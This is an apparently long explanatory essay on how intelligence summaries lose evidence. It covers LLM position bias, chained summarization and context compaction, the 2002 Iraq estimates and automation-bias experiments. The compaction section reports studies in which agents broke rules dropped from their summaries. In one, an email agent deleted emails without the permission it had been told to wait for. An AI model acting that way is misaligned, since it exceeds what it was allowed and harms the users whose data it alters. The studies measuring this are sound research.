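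The sum runs from *r* = 1 to *H*, and α is the share of a token's state that comes from mixing in each layer, which was one half in the example. The first term is a spike at the last token and represents content that this token kept through every layer. The sum covers content that was mixed in *r* layers and stayed in place in the rest, and C(H,r) is the number of ways to choose those *r* layers.

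The theory predicts that a network should favour the two ends of its input even before training, and that RoPE, a common type of position encoding, should make no difference at that stage. Chowdhury tested both predictions on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE left the pattern almost unchanged. A network can still learn during training to use the encodings in ways that favour nearby text, so these results do not contradict Herasimchyk and colleagues.

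Every part of the formula's sum either stays level or shrinks as *x* increases, so influence keeps falling until just before the last token, which the phrase "lost in the middle" obscures. An untrained network therefore favours the last token but not the last report as a whole. Chowdhury found that training spread the advantage over roughly the final 10 to 15% of the text. If this also held for a much longer input, the advantage would cover the last four to six reports in the brigade file.

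### What training adds

In Chowdhury's test, positions in the middle of the input still had less influence after training than those near either end. The most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential ones before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. The trained model also developed narrow peaks of influence at the boundaries between documents. Passages near the start or end of a report may therefore have more influence, even when the report is in the middle of the file.

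One possible reason, proposed in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), is that ordinary long-text training does not teach models that any position can hold crucial information. Training a small model on questions whose answers lay in short segments scattered through inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens greatly reduced its neglect of the middle. This is good evidence that training can change the pattern, whatever caused it.

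Earlier experiments had already ruled out instruction tuning as the origin of the bias. This stage of training teaches a model to follow instructions, and its examples often put the instructions first, which could have taught models to favour the start. But *Lost in the Middle* reports a U-shaped accuracy curve for MPT-30B even before tuning. The gap between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before tuning and about 4 points after, so tuning seems to have reduced the bias.

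The same paper includes a rough test of masking. Flan-UL2 has a component that processes text in both directions, so early passages can be interpreted in light of later ones. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was no longer than its training inputs, but the U-shaped pattern reappeared on longer inputs. These results are consistent with masking contributing to the bias, but Flan-UL2 differs from the other models in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

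### Why influence is not the same as inclusion

Chowdhury measures influence as how much a small change to an input token would change the network's final state. This measure does not show whether the change would make an answer better or worse, and Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that it measures retrieval accuracy.

A trained network can also give a token attention because of its content. In the random-code task, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B found the right code almost every time when the request came before the list as well as after it, even though both models use causal masking. If the network's design had determined the outcome, adding the earlier request could not have helped the models find codes in the middle of the list.

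Summarizing is even harder to capture with a single measurement of influence, because a model writes a 200-word brief in more than 200 steps and can draw on a different part of the file at each one. The launchers can appear in the brief if they influence only a few of those steps. But report 20 could affect many steps, perhaps through its dates and place names, without the brief ever mentioning the launchers.

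The theories are best understood as explaining why evidence at some positions in the input starts at a disadvantage. Experiments are needed to measure how much of it remains in a finished summary.

### Finding a fact and choosing to report it

Recent position tests mostly measure whether a model can find information it is asked for. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. These reports are closer to intelligence reporting than Wikipedia passages are, because they are long, formal and full of names and dates.

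The models averaged 73% on questions about a detail in one paragraph, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 80%. Accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the report. Performance also dipped in the middle when models had to write a missing paragraph, so the effect had not disappeared by 2025.

When the task was to choose a missing sentence from a list, most models did best on sentences from the middle of the document. Li and colleagues attribute this not to better understanding but to superficial clues, such as repeated names, which help more with the concrete sentences in the middle than with the general ones at either end. The average score was only 21%.

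Moving the instruction closer to the missing sentence also improved accuracy nearby and reduced it further away. An analyst who pastes in forty reports and types a request at the end may therefore be favouring the last reports, probably without intending to.

Newer models, such as the GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 systems in Singha Roy and colleagues' tests of research agents, may well do better. There do not appear to be published results that show how the leading models of late 2026 perform at each position in files like these. But even a perfect retrieval score would settle only part of the matter, because requests differ in how much they tell the model to look for:

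| Request | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| "How many launchers were in their shelters on 12 March?" | Find a fact that the question describes |
| "Has the brigade left its garrison?" | Find everything that bears on the departure and weigh it |
| "Summarize these reports." | Decide what matters, then select it |

The first request contains the words "launchers", "shelters" and "12 March", which attention can match to the right passage wherever it appears. The third contains none of these, so the model has to pick out report 20 from the 40 reports by importance alone. A model could therefore answer the first request correctly every time and still leave the launchers out of every summary.

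Du and colleagues found that Gemini recognized hedges more reliably than it preserved them. This also suggests that a model's success on a direct test of an ability is weak evidence that it will use that ability unprompted.

A tester could put the launcher report in positions 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and at each position ask for a summary in some runs and ask a direct question about the launchers in others. If the model answers the question correctly at every position but omits the launchers from summaries at some of them, it can find the fact but does not select it for the summary. If the answers and summaries both miss the launchers at the same positions, the model probably has trouble finding the fact.

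Such a test needs many runs because models produce different summaries of the same input. It would take about 80 summaries at each position to have a good chance of distinguishing an inclusion rate of 80% from one of 60%.

### Files in order of date or source

News articles usually put the most important information first, so a model that favours the start of an article will often capture the main point. People who compile intelligence reports normally sort them by date, source or agency, so the decisive report can appear anywhere in the compilation.

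Suppose the brigade file contains 15 reports from human sources, 17 intercepts and 8 imagery reports, sorted by source. The report on the launchers could then stand in very different places:

| Order of the sections | Place of the imagery reports |
|---|---|
| Imagery, human sources, intercepts | 1–8 |
| Human sources, imagery, intercepts | 16–23 |
| Human sources, intercepts, imagery | 33–40 |

The evidence is the same in all three cases, so a careful analyst would reach the same conclusion each time. A model with a strong position bias might mention the launchers in one summary and omit them from another, so the advice the commander receives could depend on a filing convention.

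If models favour the end of long inputs, sorting reports by date with the newest last will make them favour the latest information, which is often what a commander needs. But the newest report is not always the most important, and a correction can arrive at any time. For example, if report 22 withdraws the clerk's account in report 1 because the driver has denied it, a summary that uses report 1 and misses report 22 would present a claim that the service no longer believes.

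A summary may omit a report in the middle of a file because no other report repeats its content, rather than because of its position. Summaries tend to favour points that several sources repeat. If only report 20 mentions launchers, a summary may still leave them out after that report is moved to the end. Testers therefore need to vary position and repetition separately to tell which caused the omission.

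An analyst can put the most important reports where a model performs best only if someone already knows which reports those are. If nobody has read the file, finding them is part of the model's task. The best position also varies by model and input length, as Wan and colleagues' results for SummHay illustrate.

An analyst can at least have the same file summarized twice, with its contents in a different order each time, and compare the results. A fact that appears in only one summary is worth checking, although random variation could also explain the difference. Agreement between the summaries is less informative, since both could omit the launchers.

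## Losses when summaries are made from summaries

A system that cannot take in all forty brigade reports at once has to work in stages. It might retrieve the relevant reports, summarize each one, merge those summaries into a digest, and shorten the digest into a 200-word brief. Each stage can lose something different:

| Stage | What goes in | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The service's archive | An imagery report that mentions "vehicles under cover" but not "launchers" |
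| Summarize each report | One report | The note that the clerk heard about the departure from a driver |
| Merge | Forty short summaries | The conflict between the clerk's account and the imagery |
| Shorten | One digest | The dissent and the "low confidence" |

Summarizing reports one at a time can hide conflicts between them. A model given only report 20, without report 1's description of a departure, may leave out six launchers in their shelters as a routine detail. The model that merges the summaries then has no evidence of the conflict.

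No later stage can restore the launchers, because each works only from the text that the previous one produced. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) makes the same point about programs that summarize their own working notes: whatever a summary discards no longer reaches the model. Information theory has a general version, the data processing inequality:

> I(reports; brief) ≤ I(reports; digest)

Here *I* is the amount of information that one text carries about another. The model writing the brief receives only the digest. It could still add "this reporting is unconfirmed" because briefs often contain that phrase, but that would be a guess, and the model might add the same words to a report that three sources had confirmed.

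Small losses add up quickly. If each of the four stages keeps 90% of the qualifying facts that it receives, the brief keeps about two-thirds of them:

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The brigade file has six qualifying facts, so on average about four would survive. If each is lost or kept independently of the others, the chance that all six survive is 8%. A checker who compares each stage with the one before will measure 90% retention every time, which looks acceptable. To keep 90% of the facts across the whole chain, each stage would have to keep about 97%.

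### Retrieving the evidence

In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 415 public reports from think tanks, governments, international bodies and other publishers. They split the reports into 55,353 passages and used a model to write 5,525 questions from the reports' text. They then ran 15 search systems on the 4,980 best questions. Every system placed a passage from the right report in its top ten results at least 93% of the time.

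Finding all the necessary passages was harder. A simple keyword search, which did about as well as the best systems, found 89% of them for factual questions and 78% for questions about risk. The real losses are probably larger, because a model wrote the reference answers from passages found by a similar search, and evidence missed by that earlier search could not be counted as a loss.

The researchers then gave six models the right evidence for 250 questions. The best model's answers were still flawed on 28% of factual questions, 38% of comparisons, 47% of questions requiring inference and 70% of questions about risk. The last figure is uncertain because risk questions make up only about 4% of the benchmark, or roughly ten of the 250. Many of the flaws were minor, and all six were small or mid-sized models with downloadable weights, so the leading models would presumably do better. But a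 question like "Has the brigade left its garrison?" requires inference, and a model may answer it badly even when it has the right passages.

Some reports may never reach the search system. Two of the 415 yielded no retrievable passages, and the researchers skipped them. Commercial services also often refused to process text about conflicts and humanitarian crises, so the researchers ran their own model to write the questions. In a working chain of summaries, a refusal could remove a whole report, and nobody would know unless the system recorded the refusal.

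### Merging and rewriting

Models commonly either merge summaries of individual reports in pairs, repeating until one remains, or keep a running summary and update it with each new report. For 40 reports, pairwise merging takes six rounds, while a running summary that starts with report 1 is updated 39 times. If every rewrite keeps 99% of the qualifying facts, pairwise merging preserves 94% of those in the first summary, and the running summary preserves only 68%.

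In Wan and colleagues' tests, methods that processed documents in pieces gave less faithful summaries than a single pass. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) proposes adding source passages at every merge, either beside the partial summaries or in place of them, so that the merging model has some of the original wording. However, each merge uses only passages selected at the level below, so a sentence about the launchers that is left out of the first selection cannot return later.

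Repeated rewriting can also distort a text that nobody is trying to shorten. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly tested chains of machine translation and found that longer chains degraded the information more. Adding languages or models often degraded it too. An intercept that one model translates and another summarizes goes through a short chain like these. Rewriting can also make a text sound more certain, as it did when Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase sentences about X-rays.

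### Agents that summarize their own notes

The most detailed recent measurements of repeated summarizing come from studies of agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing a program. When an agent's record of its work nears the limit of the context window, the agent summarizes the record and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. *RECAP* (2026) explains that each later compaction summarizes the previous summary along with the newer work, so early information reaches the latest summary only if every earlier summary included it.

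Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 unusual project rules, such as a ban on a popular piece of software, into a simulated conversation and compacted it three times:

| Round | Total compression | Rules left | Share kept in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 74% |

If each round had kept 91% of the rules, three-quarters would have survived. The first round cut the text to a ninth and lost few rules, while the later rounds only roughly halved it and lost many more. Perhaps the first round removed mostly padding, so the later ones had little left to cut except substance. Intelligence assessments are already condensed, so the later rounds may better show what happens when a model shortens one.

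The model continued confidently and broke rules that it no longer had. But when Zahn and Chana asked directly about individual facts missing from another summary, it replied that it did not have the information. A commander can therefore find a gap by asking about it, but has to know what to ask.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed stronger models through many more rounds. The agents had to recreate a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no unoriginal code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

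Compacting more often barely changed the newer models' task scores. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Saving the full conversation to a file did not improve scores, and an agent may have little reason to search that file for information it does not know it has lost.

The effect also depends on the task. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents searching for information did worse when compaction came later in the task, while programming agents did better. Summarizing an archive seems closer to the search tasks.

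Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an email agent to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average.

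Salle and colleagues found a much higher figure, 81%, in real programming sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted many of the instructions into long conversations assembled from unrelated ones, which probably made the instructions look unimportant. They raised retention above 90% by extracting the instructions and storing them separately from the summary.

None of these rates carries over directly to intelligence, because an instruction to an agent is not the same as a caveat about a source. But a summary can omit either and still be usable. An agent can continue its task without "do not act until I tell you to", and a brief can report the brigade's departure without mentioning that the clerk never saw it.

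### The same kinds of fact disappear each time

In the real sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, some kinds of facts were lost more often than others, whereas the 66% calculation assumes that every fact is equally likely to be lost. Summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information required to continue a task but drop details that affect only whether it is continued correctly.

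Suppose a set of reports contains 100 qualifying facts. In one chain of summaries, each stage keeps 90% of the facts it receives, whatever their kind. In another, 80 of the facts always survive. The other 20 are facts such as dissents and notes about a source's access, and each stage loses half of those it receives.

| After stage | Equal risk: facts left | Unequal risk: sturdy | Unequal risk: fragile | Unequal risk: total |
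|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 81 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 3 | 73 | 80 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 66 | 80 | 1.3 | 81.3 |

Both chains have 90% coverage after the first stage. After four stages, the second has higher overall coverage (81% against 66%) but has lost nearly all of the dissents and access notes. Choosing a chain by overall coverage would therefore mean choosing the one that omits most of the disagreement.

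The rate of loss also varies between rounds. In the programming test, the first summary kept 69% of the rules. At that rate almost none would have survived to the tenth summary, yet 36% did, probably because the average combines a model that drops nearly everything at once with one that keeps most of its rules. Zahn and Chana's later rounds, however, lost more than expected from the first. The 66% therefore illustrates how losses accumulate, but it can't be used to predict the loss in any particular system.

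### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Human writers lost the same kinds of information long before language models could summarize. In October 2002, US agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, on Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper on the same subject, with key judgments drawn from the classified estimate's. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two.

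| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that all key aspects" of the programme are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tons, but "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
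| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; an Air Force footnote disagrees | "Most analysts" think so; no footnote |

The officer in charge of the white paper told the committee that removing "we" was purely stylistic. Nobody had yet decided whose name would go on the paper, so readers might not know who "we" were. The officer also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that the contents were assessments. The heading may have been enough for specialists, but most of the public had no classified version to compare with it. A 1998 white paper on Iraq had avoided "we" almost entirely and still kept hedges such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

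The officials had a different reason for leaving out the names of dissenting agencies. They feared that Iraq would learn which cover stories American analysts found believable. But the omission also concealed that the dissenters included the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones. The phrase "most intelligence specialists" was misleading too. The four agencies that analysed all types of intelligence on the tubes were split evenly, and the majority came from counting two agencies that mainly collected intelligence.

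Much of the uncertainty had been lost before anyone wrote the public version of the estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes "layering", in which analysts build an assessment on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainties forward. In its example, analysts treated a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They relied largely on this sign to judge that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment became the main basis for the conclusion that Iraq had renewed production and stockpiled up to 500 tons of chemical agent. Readers of the estimate could not tell how little direct evidence supported that conclusion.

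The estimate's key judgments were also firmer than its main text. One CIA analyst said that the flat statement that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess". Another said that parts of the estimate came from earlier publications. The white paper's key judgments were therefore an edited version of a summary of an assessment that drew on older assessments.

### Warnings missing from the British dossier

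Britain published its own dossier in September 2002, drawing on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which advises ministers. In March the JIC had called intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy", and in early September it warned that "intelligence remains limited". The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler review after its chairman, found that the dossier did not make these warnings clear enough. The dossier did say in general terms that intelligence could not reveal everything. But it also explained that protecting sources limited the detail it could include, which may have led readers to assume that the government had stronger evidence that it had not published.

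The JIC put its warnings in the body of its assessments, not in the key judgments, so anyone who shortened an assessment by copying its front page would have lost them. The September assessment examined how Iraq might use its weapons if attacked, and the dossier ran the assessment's points together and dropped caveats. The assessment indicated that chemical and biological munitions "could be" with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. One passage of the dossier stated instead that Iraqi forces "are able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes".

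The Butler review also found evidence that people can preserve qualifications. It examined several hundred JIC assessments and judged that they generally reported the original intelligence correctly and represented its reliability fairly, with the 45-minute report an exception. In the British case, the most serious loss of warnings came when officials rewrote material for a new audience. The review identified a slower loss as well. Analysts sometimes had good reasons to adopt worst-case estimates, but later assessments tended not to make clear that they were worst cases, so the estimates risked becoming accepted wisdom without their caveats.

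The two cases show that people also make such omissions. They do not show how often, because investigators chose both cases after the intelligence had proved wrong. The documents were also unusual as summaries. The British government wanted material to support its policy, and Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* points out that a draft of the American white paper existed in July 2002, before the estimate it supposedly summarized. A fair comparison would give people and models the same reports, stages and length limits, then count the qualifying facts each group kept.

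## Missed alarms in automation-bias experiments

People can also miss information that is still in the material in front of them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often this happens when an automated aid fails to point the information out. In the duty officer's case, the program failed to send an alert (an aid miss), and the officer did not check the garrison images (an operator omission error).

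To measure such errors, researchers give two groups the same task and the same instruments to read. One group also has an aid that monitors the instruments and normally announces every event that requires a response, but the researchers set it to miss a few. If the group with the aid misses more of these unannounced events than the group without it, the aid is the likely reason.

### The flight-simulator experiment

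The best-known comparison of this kind is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, a continuous task that took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing.

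Each student faced 100 such events in eight trials, which together lasted a little over an hour. Half the students had an aid that displayed messages about the events and recommended a response. It gave correct messages for 88 events, wrong instructions for six and no message for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Only three of the 40 later described the aid as completely reliable.

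| Average per student | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses on the 88 events with correct messages | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

For the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing the event. The 41% therefore includes only events for which students pressed no button.

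Skitka's report also puts the aided students' accuracy on these six events at 65%, which would mean that they missed 35%. This seems to be a slip. An average of 2.44 misses out of six is 41%, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same figure in its account of the published paper. The aided students' total score also adds up only with 2.44 misses:

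> 83.03 announced events + 3.56 unannounced events + 2.08 wrong instructions not followed = 88.67

On average, the students followed the other 3.92 wrong instructions, or 65% of the total, which may be where the stray figure came from. Psychologists call it a commission error when a person follows an aid's recommendation although other information shows that the aid is wrong.

The aid reduced students' total mistakes across all 100 events but made them much worse at catching the events it missed. According to the abstract of the published paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true of the missed events and not of all 100. Such an aid is useful if it misses only trivial events, but could be dangerous if it misses engine fires, even if people make fewer mistakes overall.

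### Reliance and compliance

An aid that monitors for an event can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose the program that watches the garrison runs for 1,000 hours, and launchers leave during 20 of them:

| | Launchers leave | No launchers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 hits | 45 false alarms |
| No alert | 2 misses | 935 correct silences |

A user's response to alerts can differ from their response to silence. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write that too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance leads to operator omission errors.

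The duty officer has much better grounds for reliance than for compliance. Only 18 of the 63 alerts (29%) are real, but no launchers leave in 935 of the 937 hours without an alert (99.8%). An officer could reasonably doubt every alert and still assume that silence means no launchers are leaving.

In experiments, false alarms tend to make people slower to act on alerts (lower compliance) and less willing to depend on silence (lower reliance). Misses mainly reduce reliance, with at most a smaller effect on compliance. If people responded only to the odds that an alert or a silence was correct, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. One possible reason for the difference is that users notice a false alarm when they check and find nothing, but may not discover a miss if they never check.

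Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's eyes while they flew a simulated drone. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. When an aid misses more events, people rely on it less, spend more time watching the raw readings to catch what it misses, and do worse at their other tasks.

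A designer can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, because both depend on how much evidence the aid needs before it alerts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes this trade-off. If the garrison program alerted whenever any vehicle moved, it would probably catch all 20 departures, but the officer would soon stop looking up at the alerts. Researchers are still working out how the balance between the two errors affects people's trust and behaviour. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, using a simulated task in which people had to keep drones from colliding.

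### Professional pilots

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots because students in a laboratory might simply have been careless. The pilots came from "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, they made errors of both omission and commission.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, although they later answered in a questionnaire that a fire could not be diagnosed from this message alone. Knowing the correct procedure was therefore not enough to make them follow it. Because this was a commission error, the result does not measure how often pilots miss unannounced events.

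Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. This does not show that a stronger sense of responsibility would have helped the others, because careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to feel accountable. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after the experiment.

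### Two-person crews, training and prompts

Skitka's report to NASA covers five studies, but only two measured operator omission errors. The other three used written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant to examine why people follow wrong instructions. A written scenario puts all the information in front of the reader, so it cannot measure whether someone would notice an unannounced event.

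The second study on omission errors used the same flight task, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped to monitor the gauges and the map. The researchers also varied the training and the display:

- Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must check them.
- Others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid both.
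- For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. None of these measures significantly changed that number, but training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six with the normal training to 2.59. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*: pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events, and training reduced only commission errors.

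The failure of the "Verify" prompt is not very surprising, because the prompt appeared only when the aid displayed an instruction, so students never saw it during an unannounced event. The requirement to check instructions had the same limitation, since an aid miss left no instruction to check. The training about both errors is a better test because it covered the need to monitor the gauges even without a message, but it did not measurably help either.

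The result for pairs probably understates how much a second person could help, because the students who assisted also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. A colleague who only watched the gauges might well have caught more events. Pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center took part in a parallel study, but they all worked in pairs, so there were no single pilots for comparison.

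### Why people miss unannounced events

Skitka offered several explanations to Aviation Today. People prefer to save mental effort, and an aid that is usually right makes that easy. They also tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which is called social loafing, and may treat the computer as another member of the group. Some may regard it as an authority that knows better than they do.

The flight-simulator experiment gives some support to the idea of shared responsibility. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more unannounced events, with a correlation of 0.44. However, they answered the questionnaire after the trials, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than an attitude that caused it.

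Blind faith in the aid is a less likely explanation, because the aided students underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, and they still missed two-fifths of the events that it did not announce.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention plays the central part. They argue that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, overlaps with automation bias, though researchers had usually studied the two separately. Complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight simulator, for example, a student following the moving target has less attention for the gauges, and the aid seems to make looking at them unnecessary.

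Attention can also fail after a person has looked. In some experiments, participants opened all the information they needed to recognize a wrong recommendation and followed it anyway. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) describe this as "looking but not seeing" in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. An eye-tracker or a log of opened files would record that these participants had checked, so such records cannot prove that someone took in the information.

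According to Parasuraman and Manzey, the result depends on the person, the situation and the aid together. The evidence on individual factors is uneven:

| Factor | Effect on missed events |
|---|---|
| Several tasks at once | Complacency appears under these conditions |
| A more reliable aid | Fewer aid misses, but people are less likely to catch those that remain |
| Expertise and practice | Experts are also susceptible, and simple practice does not remove complacency |
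| Accountability | No significant effect when researchers imposed it on pilots |
| A second person | No significant effect in student pairs |
| Training about automation bias | No significant effect on omission errors |

A more reliable aid misses fewer events, but it also gives users less reason to keep checking. Suppose an aid misses 10 events in 100 and its users catch half of them, so five go unnoticed. If a better aid misses only four but its users catch one of those, three go unnoticed. The better aid is still safer overall, though each of its misses is more likely to do harm. In other cases, a steep enough fall in checking could cancel the improvement.

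### Mammograms

In breast screening, clinicians called readers examine X-ray images of the breast and decide whether to recall the patient for further tests. A computer-aided detection tool marks areas that might be cancerous, while the image itself stays in front of the reader. The marks are meant to draw attention to areas the reader might have overlooked. Readers are not supposed to take the absence of a mark as evidence that an area is harmless.

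Earlier studies had concluded that tools for detecting cancer in medical images either helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that the tool helped some readers with some cases but led some readers to make more errors on others, which the average had hidden. If ten readers each find two more cancers with a tool and another ten each miss two more, the average does not change, but a patient's chance of having a cancer found depends on which reader sees the image.

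They propose three main ways in which a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- The reader searches the image less thoroughly because there are no marks.
- The reader notices a suspicious area but dismisses it because the tool did not mark it.
- The reader becomes less cautious about borderline areas and waits for a mark before deciding to recall the patient.

Only in the first problem have readers stopped looking. A designer who assumes that all readers have stopped looking might require them to record a provisional decision before they see the marks. This could help with the first problem, but it would take time, and readers who knew the marks were coming might still be less cautious in that decision.

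Readers made some errors even though they reported that they did not trust the tool. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may rely on it anyway when a case is very uncertain and they have no better source of information. False marks can also cause errors. A reader who sees a cluster of obviously wrong marks may spend so much effort on them that little is left for the rest of the image. The reader may also dismiss a correct mark among them and so miss a cancer that the tool found.

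### Electronic prescriptions

Lyell and colleagues tested the effect of missed alerts in software that doctors use to order medicines. They gave 120 medical students in Australia nine fictional patients each, with a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe. Every list contained one serious mistake, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. For three patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it warned of the mistake. For the remaining three, it missed the mistake and gave a false alert about a safe medicine.

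| Software | Dangerous prescriptions missed | Safe medicines wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missed mistake and false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the drug reference built into the software. The share of dangerous prescriptions the students missed was still 29 percentage points higher when the software failed to flag them than when the students worked without alerts.

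This increase is smaller than the 38 points in the flight simulator, but the medical students missed almost half of the mistakes even without an aid. Unaided students in the simulator missed only 3% of the gauge and map events. Recognizing that two drugs are dangerous together takes knowledge as well as attention, so a person can read the whole list carefully and still miss the problem.

The high error rate without alerts also means that even a poor aid could be worthwhile. If the students' error rates stayed the same, the software would reduce the number of missed mistakes as long as it failed to warn about fewer than 59% of them:

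> 8.3% × 0.41 + 77.8% × 0.59 ≈ 49%

In practice the rates would change, because people who found that an aid missed half of all mistakes would probably stop relying on it.

The design makes it hard to isolate the effect of a missing alert. Whenever the software missed a mistake, it also gave a false alert about something else. Students may have spent their effort on that alert, or taken it as a sign that the software had checked the whole list. Adding a group whose software missed mistakes but gave no false alerts would have separated these effects. The students also had little prescribing experience, and their mistakes could not harm anyone, so the rates for practising doctors could be quite different.

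Lyell and colleagues expected more errors when they lengthened the lists from three medicines to eight or interrupted the students with a dose calculation. Neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. They suspect the longer lists were not difficult enough to matter, since students without alerts did about equally badly on short and long lists. Interrupted students could easily resume because the partly completed order was still on the screen.

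Competing tasks alone do not easily explain these results. The students could take as long as they liked, and nothing disappeared after ten seconds. Automation bias evidently does not require a second task that constantly draws people's eyes away. Parasuraman and Manzey's broader account fits the prescribing results better, because it allows that people can also pay too little attention to information in front of them.

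### Bias or sensible sampling

Some researchers object to calling all of this bias. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so a sensible person checks a reliable system less often than an unreliable one and will occasionally miss something. Moray, whom Alberdi and colleagues cite, argues that the term "complacency" unfairly blames operators for problems that often lie in the aid's design. Wickens and Dixon argue that people may know an aid is imperfect but depend on it to save attention for other work.

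On this view, whether to check depends on a simple comparison:

> Checking is worthwhile when p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the aid has missed an event, *L* is the loss from not noticing it and *c* is the effort a check takes. In the garrison example, launchers leave in two of the 937 silent hours, so an hourly check is worthwhile only if missing a departure is worse than making about 470 checks. That is probably true for a missile brigade but might not be for a delivery van.

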